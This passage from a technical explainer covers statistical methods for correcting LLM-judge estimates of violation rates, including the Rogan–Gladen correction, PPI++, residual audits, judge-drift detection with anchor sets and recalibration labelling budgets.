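The numerator subtracts the flag rate the judge would have if no output broke the rule. The denominator, Youden's J, is how much the flag rate would rise if the base rate went from 0 to 100%. Statisticians call this formula the Rogan–Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper on medical screening tests.

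In the running example, sensitivity and specificity were both 0.9 on the old generator, so J is 0.8. The judge flags 11.6% of the second generator's outputs, and the formula gives (0.116 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.02, which is the correct base rate. The judge flags 20% of the third generator's outputs, and the formula gives (0.20 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.125, but the actual base rate is 0.20. With the judge's actual sensitivity on that generator, 0.6, the formula would give the right answer, 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.20. EM also converged to 0.02 and 0.125 in the previous section because, when a judge only flags or passes, both methods solve the same equation.

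If the error rates are wrong, the formula can also give an impossible result, such as a base rate of −5% from a flag rate of 6%. Lee and colleagues' code replaces negative estimates with 0, so an operator who uses it should check the original value first.

### What has to carry over from the old labels

Lee and colleagues argue that the correction remains valid under any change in base rate, as long as the judge's verdict depends only on whether an output really breaks the rule.

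They compare the correction with other ways of using old labels, each of which assumes that something different has stayed fixed. In the running example, these methods give the following base rates:

| Method | What it takes from the old generator | Second generator (true rate 2%) | Third generator (true rate 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw flag rate | nothing | 11.6% | 20.0% |
| Old base rate | 20% violations | 20.0% | 20.0% |
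| Difference | 6 points more flags than violations | 5.6% | 14.0% |
| Meaning of each verdict | 69% of flagged and 2.7% of passed outputs are violations | 10.4% | 16.0% |
| Rogan–Gladen | sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 | 2.0% | 12.5% |

The Rogan–Gladen correction is the only estimate that is right for the second generator, but it is the furthest from the truth for the third. The raw flag rate is correct for the third generator by coincidence, because the 80 false flags per 1,000 outputs offset the 80 missed violations.

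In a simulation, Lee and colleagues kept the share of correct answers at 50% in the test data and varied it from 25% to 75% in the calibration data. Of the estimates they compared, only theirs stayed unbiased. But they gave the simulated judge the same error rates in both datasets, so the result confirms the algebra. It does not show that a real judge's error rates would stay the same.

Their tests on real data don't settle the question either. They estimated how often people preferred each of six chatbots in Chatbot Arena, taking the calibration labels for each chatbot from a random tenth of its own comparisons. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95 to 99% of trials, which supports the method when the labels come from the generator being measured.

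As an extension, the paper proposes estimating error rates separately for different kinds of responses, such as short and long ones, then combining the corrected results. This could work for a new generator that writes longer answers, provided length is what changes the judge's error rates.

### Using labels from the new generator

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) makes no assumption about the old generator because it uses labels from the new one. People label a random sample of the new generator's outputs, and the operator calculates how far the judge's flag rate in that sample exceeds the true violation rate. Subtracting this excess from the flag rate on all the other outputs gives an estimate that is right on average, however poor the judge is. For the second generator, the sample would on average contain 11.6% flags and 2% violations, so the estimate is 11.6 − 9.6 = 2%. For the third,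 both rates would average 20%, so the excess is zero and the estimate is 20%.

A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight, λ:

estimate = violation rate in the sample + λ × (flag rate on the other outputs − flag rate in the sample).

A weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI, and a weight of 0 uses only the labels. With many unlabelled outputs, the best weight is the chance that a flagged output is a violation minus the chance that a passed one is. That is about 0.15 for the second generator and 0.5 for the third. For a useless judge, the best weight is 0.

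Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that PPI has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples unless the judge is perfect. With the best weight, PPI++ has the lowest variance that any standard estimator can reach from flag-or-pass verdicts. Both results assume that the labelled outputs are a random sample from the generator being measured. For the running example, their formulas give these standard errors, in percentage points, with 200 labels and an unlimited number of verdicts:

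| Method | Second generator | Third generator |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| PPI++ | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| PPI | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.7 | 4.9 |

For the second generator, the judge adds almost no information beyond the labels, and two of the three methods that use the judge do worse than using the labels alone. These figures are approximate because a sample of 200 would contain only about four violations.

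Lee and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their own method. When a judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, the correction is more precise than using the same number of labels directly only if the base rate is between 17% and 83%. When both sensitivity and specificity are below about 0.85, the correction is never more precise. Of the seven judges they assessed this way, none was accurate enough for one model's comparisons in Chatbot Arena, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval.

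The correction can add more error through noise than it removes by reducing bias. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the raw verdicts ranked the six Chatbot Arena models correctly in 86% of trials, but the corrected estimates did so in only 46%. With Gemini 3 Flash, a less accurate judge, the correction raised the share of correct rankings from 0% to 37%.

Chen and colleagues compared the methods on people's choices between Claude Opus 4 and three rival models, labelling about 41 to 49 comparisons per rival. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with the Rogan–Gladen correction, 35 to 44 with PPI and 27 to 30 with PPI++. The paper doesn't report intervals from the labels alone, but with that many labels they should be no more than about 23 to 26 points wide. The judges' verdicts therefore seem to have added no precision here, even with PPI++.

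The one practical advantage of the Rogan–Gladen correction is that it can use labels the operator has already paid for. The more bias those old labels introduce, the smaller this advantage is.

### Why the bias grows as 1/J

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* proves that PPI++ can reuse another generator's labels only by becoming the Rogan–Gladen correction. If the judge's error rates are the same on both generators, a one-point change in the base rate moves the flag rate by J points. PPI++ must therefore weight the difference in flag rates by 1/J, which is 1.25 in the running example. The old generator had 20% violations and 26% flags, and the second has 11.6% flags, so the estimate for the second is 20 + 1.25 × (11.6 − 26) = 2%, as before.

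Every method that shares labels in this way has to divide by J, and this also magnifies any mismatch between the generators. If J is measured on the old generator and each change is the new value minus the old one, the paper's formula for the bias is

bias = [π × change in sensitivity − (1 − π) × change in specificity] / J.

For the third generator, this is 0.2 × (−0.3) / 0.8 = −0.075, which accounts for the whole gap between 12.5% and 20%.

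When violations are rare, specificity matters far more than sensitivity, because nearly all outputs are compliant. If specificity on the second generator were 0.88 instead of 0.90, the estimate would rise from 2% to 4.5%. If sensitivity fell from 0.9 to 0.6 instead, the estimate would drop only to 1.25%. With a J of 0.3, the same loss of specificity would add 6.5 percentage points to the estimate.

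The paper also simulates a comparison between two models whose true accuracies differ by 5 points. When J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction had more bias than the raw verdicts, and its intervals contained the true value less often. Even with a moderately good judge, a difference in J of only 0.05 made the intervals miss it too often. PPI++ with separate labels for each model kept close to the intended 95% coverage throughout.

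A judge with a higher J limits this damage. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy* that it also preserves more of the true difference between generators. With J at 0.8, the 18-point difference in violations between the old and second generators appears as a 14.4-point difference in flags. Collot and colleagues recommend choosing judges by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which ranks judges in the same order as J.

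The main example has 1,000 labelled outputs, of which 8.3% are violations. Judge A has a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.85, and judge B has 0.57 and 0.92. B scores higher on accuracy and F1, but A scores higher on Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), by 0.61 to 0.49. In a simulation with 100,000 scenarios, choosing a judge by balanced accuracy found the one that best ranked five models in 75% of cases, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1.

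The choice between judges A and B matters less for estimating a corrected total than the difference in J suggests. By the variance formula above, the two would be almost equally precise at this base rate, because B's higher specificity makes up for its lower J. The estimate from A is less sensitive to a mismatch in error rates between generators. If specificity were one point lower on the new generator, the bias would be 1.5 points with A and 1.9 with B. Collot and colleagues assume that error rates are the same for all the models being compared, but a judge's balanced accuracy on a pooled set cannot be used to check this.

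### A biology test in which the correction reversed the result

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also tests shared labels on the MMLU-Pro answers from Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 described in an earlier section. The judge saw each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Sensitivity here is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts.

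Qwen stands in for an operator's old model, with labels on a third of the questions, and Gemma stands in for a new model without labels. The shared correction applies the judge's error rates measured on Qwen to both models. The judge is Mistral Large. The table gives Gemma's lead in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| J on Gemma's answers | 0.09 | 0.40 |
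| J on Qwen's answers | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| True lead | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's labels for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) |
| PPI++, separate labels, same total number | +14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) |
| PPI++, separate labels, twice the number | +14.2 (9.0 to 19.5) | −0.7 (−5.0 to 3.4) |

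In biology, Gemma was ahead by 4.8 points, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval far from zero. The correction more than doubled the error in the raw verdicts.

Most of this error comes from the difference in sensitivity. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. With Qwen's rates, the correction counted the extra rejections as wrong answers and put Gemma's accuracy at 24%, when it was 77%. The bias formula predicts about 45 points of this 52-point error. Qwen's own estimate was also too low, at 58% instead of 72%, because dividing by J also magnifies sampling noise.

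The operator would have had clear warning after labelling some of Gemma's answers. The paper's proposed diagnostic, the difference in J, was −0.289 (interval −0.456 to −0.125). With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the difference was larger, and the shared correction put Gemma 3 behind by 21.8 points.

PPI++ correctly ranked Gemma above Qwen but overestimated the lead. This seems to be mainly because the labelled sample happened to exaggerate it. The published error rates imply that Gemma answered 193 of the 239 labelled questions correctly and Qwen 163, a lead of 12.6 points. PPI++ relies mostly on the labels when the judge is poor, so its estimates were close to that lead and nearly the same with both judges. The paper instead interprets the overestimate as a sign that even PPI++ performs badly when the judge is poor.

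### When the difference in J looks acceptable

In mathematics, the diagnostics gave little cause for concern. J was moderate for both models, and the interval for the difference (−0.253 to 0.016) included zero. The diagnostics looked even better with Gemma 4 31B as the judge, with J at 0.64 and 0.67 and a difference of −0.030 (−0.140 to 0.082). The two models were almost equal, yet both judges' shared corrections put Gemma 3 clearly behind, by 8.9 and 5.7 points.

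The paper therefore treats an interval that includes zero as necessary for sharing labels but not sufficient, because a small sample may fail to detect a difference large enough to matter. Opposite changes in sensitivity and specificity can also cancel, since J adds the two. Suppose the judge is stricter with the second generator in the running example, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.85. J is still 0.8, but the judge now flags 16.6% of outputs, and the shared correction gives a base rate of 8.3% instead of 2%.

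Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately would have been a better check than comparing J. In mathematics with Mistral Large, sensitivity was 6 points lower on Gemma's answers (interval −9.9 to −2.1 points). In engineering, the interval for the difference in J again included zero, but specificity was 16 points lower on Gemma's answers (−24.5 to −7.3). The shared correction put Gemma 21 points ahead in engineering, when its true lead was about one point.

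A judge can also estimate the gap between two models well while getting both accuracies wrong. In law, Mistral Large's raw verdicts put Gemma's accuracy at 72% and Qwen's at 70%, but the true figures were 33% and 31%.

### When can two generators share labels?

As with EM, sharing labels is easiest to defend when the operator has deliberately changed the base rate and nothing else. Between two different generators, the operator has to show that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are close enough on both. The operator can use the bias formula to work out how close they need to be, given the base rate, J and the acceptable error.

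For rare violations, this check usually takes more labelling than it saves. If the base rate is 2% and J is 0.8, keeping the bias below one percentage point requires the judge's specificity on the two generators to match within about 0.8 points. Measuring a specificity of 0.9 that precisely takes about 5,200 compliant outputs from the new generator. Labelling about 750 of its outputs at random would estimate the base rate directly to within one point, with no assumption about the judge. The check takes less labelling only if the judge almost never flags compliant outputs. About 330 compliant outputs would be enough if the judge flagged none of them.

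*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* acknowledges that needing labels from each model reduces the saving. It suggests that operators can share labels in later evaluations once they have shown that a judge's error rates are stable for a given set of models. This makes sense for a team that measures the same few chatbots every week, but stability across those chatbots is weak evidence that the error rates will hold for a new one.

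Until new labels arrive, the operator can replace the fixed error rates with ranges. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method, which estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together but restricts the error rates to intervals calculated from labelled outputs. The restriction adds some bias but reduces noise. The method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of methods that treat all outputs alike, and a version that groups outputs by the judge's confidence had an error up to about 30% lower than the best alternative. However, the paper's labels come from the generator being measured, and intervals calculated from an older generator's outputs could exclude the true rates.

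In the running example, suppose the operator assumes only that sensitivity is between 0.6 and 0.9 and specificity is between 0.88 and 0.92. The second generator's base rate could then be anywhere from 0 to 7%, and the third's from 10 to 23%. The operator can conclude that the second generator breaks the rule less often than the third, but can't tell whether its rate is 1% or 5%.

The operator should first label a random sample of the new generator's outputs, including outputs that the judge passed. The sample immediately gives an unbiased estimate of the base rate, which PPI++ can make somewhat more precise. The operator can use the same labels to measure the judge's specificity on the new generator and, if the sample includes enough violations, its sensitivity. The operator needs these measurements to tell whether the old error rates are safe to use for the next count.

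## How can one tell that a calibration has expired, and how often must it be redone?

A labelled sample from a new generator shows how well the judge works at the time of the test. That result may no longer hold if the generator's developer releases an update, the judge's provider replaces the model behind its service, or users start asking about other subjects. Every check with human labels costs money, so an operator needs to know which warning signs are reliable and how long a good result is likely to last.

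### Warning signs in unlabelled scores

The easiest check is to compare the judge's new scores with those in the calibration set. This can show that a recalibration map is being applied to a range of scores where nobody has tested it. Landesberg and Narayan treat more than 5% of a new generator's scores falling outside the calibration set's range as a warning sign. Their map is flat beyond that range, so it gives any score outside it the same value as the nearest score in the calibration set.

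Changes within the tested range are harder to interpret. In their transfers between tasks, Afrin and Shihab found that how far the distribution of scores had moved did not predict how good the corrected scores were on the target task (coefficient −0.10, 95% interval −0.34 to 0.28). In the running example, the flag rate falls further with the second generator, which is safer, than with the third, whose violations the judge often misses.

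A lasting fall in scores also doesn't show which model has changed. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a judge that checks the short texts a video service uses to explain its recommendations. The paper interprets a sustained drop in the share of texts that pass at the first attempt as a sign that the generator has become worse, not that the judge has drifted, but the same drop would occur if the judge had become stricter.

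### The accuracy gap

Afrin and Shihab examine the accuracy gap, a simple check that uses labels. It is the difference in the share of correct answers between the source and the target. For a compliance judge, it is the difference between the two base rates.

A gap in base rates is a problem only if the judge's scores do not shift to match it. Suppose a judge gives half of the source outputs a score of 0.25 and half a score of 0.75, and is calibrated at both, so the base rate is 50%. If a new generator gets 0.25 on 80% of its outputs and 0.75 on the rest, and the judge is still calibrated at both scores, the base rate falls to 35%. That is a 15-point gap with no loss of calibration.

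The opposite case, where the accuracy gap is zero but the calibration has failed, is worse. In Afrin and Shihab's earlier example of two targets with identical scores, half of the outputs are violations on the source and on both targets, so the accuracy gap is zero for both targets. But the average calibration error is 0 on one target and 0.5 on the other, where the two scores have swapped meanings.

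In practice, the gap was a weak guide to the harm done by Platt scaling, measured as the change in Brier score. The correlation between the two was 0.25 across the 448 transfers on the first generator's answers (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55) and 0.09 on the second generator's answers. Afrin and Shihab estimated the gap and the harm from separate labels. Had they used the same labels for both, the first correlation would have been 0.44, so an operator who reuses labels could easily think the gap more informative than it is.

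The raw scores' Brier score on 16 labelled target answers was a better predictor, and the only measure that predicted the error of the corrected scores on both generators. It needs no more target labels than the gap does, but the same 16 labels could instead be used to fit a new temperature.

### A formal test that rarely finds a failure

The accuracy gap can still prove that a map has failed, if it is large enough. Afrin and Shihab show that

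calibration error on the target ≥ accuracy gap − change in the average corrected score − error in the average on the source.

The test estimates the right-hand side from labelled samples, subtracts an allowance for sampling error, and rejects the map if the result is above a chosen tolerance. With 95% confidence, a rejected map has an error above the tolerance. A map that the test doesn't reject may also have an error above the tolerance.

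The allowance is the test's main weakness. For six candidate maps and n labels from each side, it is 6 × √(6.33 / 2n). With 16 labels from each side, the allowance is 2.67, so the test can never reject anything, because the gap cannot exceed 1. With 1,024 labels from each side, it is 0.33, and the gap would have to exceed the other two terms by more than 0.43 to prove an error above 0.10.

In simulations based on the real records, the test detected none of the failures with 256 labels from each side, 2% with 512 and 13% with 1,024. Nearly all the maps in those simulations had an error above the tolerance, so an operator who accepted every map the test did not reject would have accepted most of the bad ones.

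### Testing the average residual

Much of that allowance covers uncertainty about the source, which the operator does not need to consider. The operator can more simply label a random sample of the new generator's outputs and compare the sample's violation rate with its average corrected score. The difference is the average residual, where each residual is the outcome (1 for a violation, 0 for a compliant output) minus the corrected score. If the average residual is not zero, the map is wrong for that generator.

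Landesberg and Narayan run this audit in *Causal Judge Evaluation*. They collected answers from five systems to the same 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts. GPT-4.1-nano scored the answers, and GPT-5 supplied the reference labels. They fitted the map from scores to labels on answers by Llama 3.3 70B, then tested it on the other four systems with a quarter of the answers labelled.

| System | Difference from the original | Result |
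|---|---|---|
| Clone | another random seed | passed |
| New prompt | another system prompt | passed |
| Larger model | Llama 3.1 405B | passed |
| Unhelpful | deliberately poor, confusing answers | failed, average residual −0.31 |

The map failed by a large margin on the unhelpful system, rating its answers 0.31 too high on average on a scale from 0 to 1. The passes are less informative because the clone is the same model with the same prompt, and the other two systems also belong to the Llama 3 family. GPT-5 supplied the labels, so the residuals would not show any mistake it shares with GPT-4.1-nano, a model from the same developer. The outcome was general quality, not rule violations, so the result does not show how often a map for violations would pass.

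The same paper found a smaller failure when GPT-4o-mini judged its own code. The average residual was −0.065, which fits the earlier evidence on self-preference.

A change in base rate alone can make a calibration map fail. In a separate test on pairs of answers, Landesberg and Narayan built calibration sets in which one side won 30% or 70% of the time, while that side won about 51% of the time in the test data. Their corrected estimates were off by 14 points in one direction or the other.

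### What can a residual test detect?

A test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting an average residual of about 2.8 × SD / √n, where SD is the standard deviation of the residuals and n is the number of labels. For yes/no outcomes and a calibrated judge, the SD is at most 0.5. At that maximum, the test can detect an average residual of about 0.14 with 100 labels and 0.07 with 400.

Landesberg and Narayan recommend about 50 to 200 labels per system. In the worst case, 50 labels can detect a residual of 0.20, and 200 can detect one of 0.10. About 20 labels would have been enough to expose the unhelpful system, but detecting a residual of 0.065 would take more than 450.

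The SD is smaller when violations are rare, so the test is more sensitive, but the errors that matter are also smaller. In the running example, suppose the operator uses the old generator to fit a map that converts a flag to a 0.69 probability of a violation and a pass to 0.027.

| | Second generator | Third generator |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap | 18 points | 0 |
| True violation rate | 2.0% | 20.0% |
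| Average corrected score | 10.4% | 16.0% |
| Average residual | −8.4 points | +4.0 points |
| Average calibration error | 8.4 points | 7.7 points |
| Labels for an 80% chance of detection | about 50 | about 610 |

The accuracy gap would not reveal the third generator's problem at all. The residual test can detect it, but it requires about twelve times as many labels as for the second generator. The map is almost equally far off for both generators, but its errors partly cancel for the third because it overstates the chance of a violation after a flag and understates it after a pass.

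Testing flagged and passed outputs separately avoids this. Suppose the operator labels 100 of the third generator's passed outputs. The map predicts 2.7 violations among them, but on average there will be 10. If the operator raises an alarm at seven or more violations, the chance of a false alarm is about 2% and the chance of catching the problem is about 88%. For graded scores, Landesberg and Narayan similarly suggest sorting the outputs into ten groups by score and testing the residual in each.

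An operator who labels flagged and passed outputs in unequal proportions has to weight each group by its share of traffic before estimating the base rate or refitting the map. As with the difference in J in the previous section, a result close to zero in a small sample doesn't prove that nothing has changed.

### When the judge itself changes

A provider can update a judge model without notice. This may have happened in Weng and colleagues' experiments, where Gemini's sensitivity to a reworded policy halved between two runs of the same test.

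One can detect a change in the judge without new labels. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) has the judge rescore a fixed set of human-labelled texts, called anchors, at regular intervals. Because the texts and labels never change, a lasting shift in the gap between score and label must come from the judge.

Random variation also moves the gap, so an operator who tests it repeatedly will eventually get a false alarm. Li first ran a significance test at the 5% level on the most recent scores, repeating it after every new score. This method, which Li calls the industry default, raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

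Li's alternative works like a series of fair bets. The monitor starts with one imaginary dollar and bets part of it on whether the next gap will be above or below its old average. If the judge is unchanged, the bets have no expected profit, and the chance of reaching $100 is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. If the judge has changed, the money tends to grow. Li ran ten of these series, one in each direction for each of five scoring criteria, so the total chance of a false alarm was at most 10%.

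In a test, Li switched the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash a quarter of the way through streams of 1,200 items. The new judge was slightly more lenient on most criteria.

| Anchors | Re-scored | Change detected, chatbot answers | Change detected, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | one every 20 items | 7% | 7% |
| 150 | one every 8 items | 62% | 38% |
| 200 | one every 5 items | 100% | 83% |

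Even the best setting took a median of about 500 items to detect the replacement. The paper calls the replacement a silent version bump, but switching from a Pro to a Flash model may be a larger change than a routine update, so a routine update could take longer to detect.

Too few anchors can also lead an operator to blame the chatbot for a change in the judge. In another test, Li artificially lowered the judge's scores while a second monitor tracked the chatbot's quality. With 50 anchors re-scored once every 20 items, the lower scores were wrongly attributed to the chatbot in 48 of 60 runs on chatbot answers. With 200 anchors re-scored once every five items, this happened in none of the runs.

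When an operator knows or suspects that the judge has changed, it is faster to re-score all the anchors at once. At the prices in Li's paper, scoring 200 texts costs about 31 cents. The operator should then compare the individual scores as well as the average. On one criterion, the new Gemini model raised the average score by only 0.05, but its scores correlated with the old model's at just 0.59, so a recalibration map fitted to the old scores could be wrong for the new ones.

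If the anchors come from the current generator, the operator can use their labels to refit the map for the new judge. But the operator can't use them to tell whether a new generator has made the judge unreliable, because they don't include the new generator's outputs.

### How fast does calibration decay?

None of these experiments measures a steady rate at which calibration decays, which would make it easy to set a schedule for redoing it. Singh and colleagues found a loss of 0.9 to 6.2 points in judge accuracy between weak and strong generators, but that is a loss per change of model, not per month.

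*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* describes weekly checks of a judge in a working service. Each week, the team sampled about 300 generated texts, including some that the judge had rejected, and favoured those about newly added titles. At least three people labelled each text, and the team compared the judge and each rater with the majority label. If the judge scored more than two standard deviations below the average rater on any measure, the team would re-tune the judge's instructions.

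This never happened during a five-week test with tens of millions of members. The paper notes that its experiments ran for months, not years, so they can't show how the judge would perform under slower changes.

The alarm was also fairly insensitive. Suppose three raters catch 95%, 90% and 85% of the bad texts. Their average is 90% and their standard deviation is 5 points, so the limit for the judge is 80%. A judge that started at 90% could miss twice as many bad texts without raising an alarm. The limit loosens as raters disagree more. The team chose this to avoid penalizing the judge for hard samples, but it makes the check weakest where the rule is least clear. The check measures agreement on verdicts, so the judge's probabilities could also drift without affecting it.

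In the weekly reading, raters also kept finding problems that did not affect the agreement figures, such as comparisons between stand-up comedy specials that shared labels but came from very different cultural settings. These problems showed that the written criteria needed revision, which no test of the judge against those criteria would have revealed.

### Schedules and triggers

With a fixed schedule, the operator checks the judge whether or not anything has happened. If checks are quarterly, a change at a random moment goes unnoticed for six and a half weeks on average, even if the next check is certain to find it. More frequent checks shorten the delay but raise more false alarms. Twelve monthly tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, and weekly tests have a 93% chance. An operator therefore needs a stricter threshold for each test, or a sequential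 method like Li's.

Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, compared re-tuning a judge's prompt on a schedule with re-tuning it when the judge's error reached a threshold. The judge rated a shopping chatbot's behaviour from 1 to 5 over 500 turns of conversation, and the mix of human ratings changed abruptly after turn 214. For the schedule, they re-tuned the prompt six times, at growing intervals. For the threshold, they re-tuned it whenever the judge's average error over the last 20 or 50 turns reached 0.4 or 0.6 points.

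They tried four triggers with each of two tuning methods, and seven of the eight combinations did at least as well as the schedule. The most sensitive trigger did best, with average errors of 0.47 and 0.49. The schedule's error was 0.53 with the first method. With the second, the paper gives 0.59 in one place and 0.55 in another, but all four triggers had lower errors than either figure.

This doesn't show that the timing was better, because the most sensitive trigger could re-tune the prompt up to 25 times. It also relied on an immediate human rating of every turn, and an operator with that many ratings would hardly need a judge.

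The experiment also gives a reason not to re-tune too eagerly. Two versions of a method that rewrites the judge's scoring rubric had errors 54% and 58% lower than the original prompt's shortly before the change, but 8% and 12% higher shortly after it. Kleinkop and colleagues think the rewritten prompts may have become too specialized to the earlier conversations, but did not test this. Each new prompt also requires checking the recalibration map again.

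For a compliance judge, the most useful triggers are events that the operator can observe without labels:

| Event | Check | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| New generator version or system prompt | Test flagged and passed outputs from the new version | yes |
| New judge version or judge prompt | Re-score the anchors and refit the map if necessary | none if the anchors are current |
| Edited rule | Relabel the borderline anchors, then re-score them all | some |
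| New language | Test outputs in that language separately | yes |
| Shift in the scores or subjects | Label a sample from the outputs that have become more common | yes |

Some changes give no clear sign that recalibration is due. A chatbot's provider can update it without notice, just as a judge's provider can, and users can gradually find new ways to provoke violations. To catch such changes, the operator needs to take a small random sample at regular intervals, even when everything seems normal.

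Such a sample has to be broken down by subject or language. In Li's experiments, a single test over all subjects never detected a mild drop in quality in only one subject, but separate tests for each subject detected it at the same cost.

### Updating the map continuously

Instead of recalibrating occasionally, one can update the calibration map with every new label. *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating* (2023) does this by adjusting the slope and intercept of Platt scaling after each outcome. It then corrects the resulting forecasts based on how earlier forecasts turned out, a step called calibeating. The combined method is guaranteed to be calibrated even if an adversary chooses the outcomes.

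The guarantee is attractive because it does not require the source and target to be alike. But it applies to a sequence of forecasts as a whole, and each forecast must be followed by its outcome. An operator who labels only a small share of outputs can therefore apply it only to those, and it does not ensure good probabilities in the first days after a new chatbot arrives.

Refitting the map on the most recent labels is simpler but has a similar delay. If an operator labels 50 outputs a week and always uses the latest 500 labels, half of them will still describe the old chatbot's outputs five weeks after a switch. Continuous updating therefore works best for gradual changes, such as a slow shift in what users ask. When the operator knows the chatbot has changed, they should test the map on new labels and, if it fails, stop using the old labels.

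### A year's labelling budget

A hypothetical chatbot starts in one language, adds a second during the year and receives four major updates. The judge's provider changes the judge model twice, and the operator edits the rule once. These event counts are assumptions, and the sample sizes come from the calculations above.

| Purpose | Times a year | Outputs labelled each time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
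| First calibration, also used as anchors | 1 | 400 | 400 |
| New generator version | 4 | 400 | 1,600 |
| New language | 1 | 400 | 400 |
| Edited rule, borderline anchors only | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| New judge version | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Random sample in the eight months without a generator update | 8 | 100 | 800 |
| Total | | | 3,300 |

If two people label each output and a third decides when they disagree, which might happen for one output in ten, the labeling takes 6,930 judgments, or about 230 hours at two minutes each. The video service's routine of 300 texts a week with three raters would take at least 46,800 judgments a year, or 1,560 hours at the same rate.

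An audit of 400 outputs could include 200 that the judge flagged and 200 that it passed. If 2.7% of passed outputs used to be violations, the operator could raise an alarm when 11 or more of the 200 passed outputs are violations. This would almost always catch a rise to 10%, but would catch a rise to 5.4% only about half the time. The monthly samples are smaller, so they can reveal only large changes.

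This budget is too small if missed violations must be very rare. An operator who finds no violations among 300 passed outputs can be 95% confident that the true share of violations is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 0.2% takes about 1,500 passed outputs with no violations, so repeating that test after each of the four updates would take 6,000 labels, nearly twice the budget. Taking more of the sample from outputs that score just below the threshold would find some missed violations sooner, but not those the judge scores very low, so part of the sample still has to be random.

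An operator who needs to spend less can skip some of the monthly samples if it decides when the chatbot is updated, because most important changes will trigger an audit anyway. If the operator rents the chatbot from a provider that updates it without notice, it should keep the monthly samples, since they may be the only way to find out that the old calibration no longer applies.
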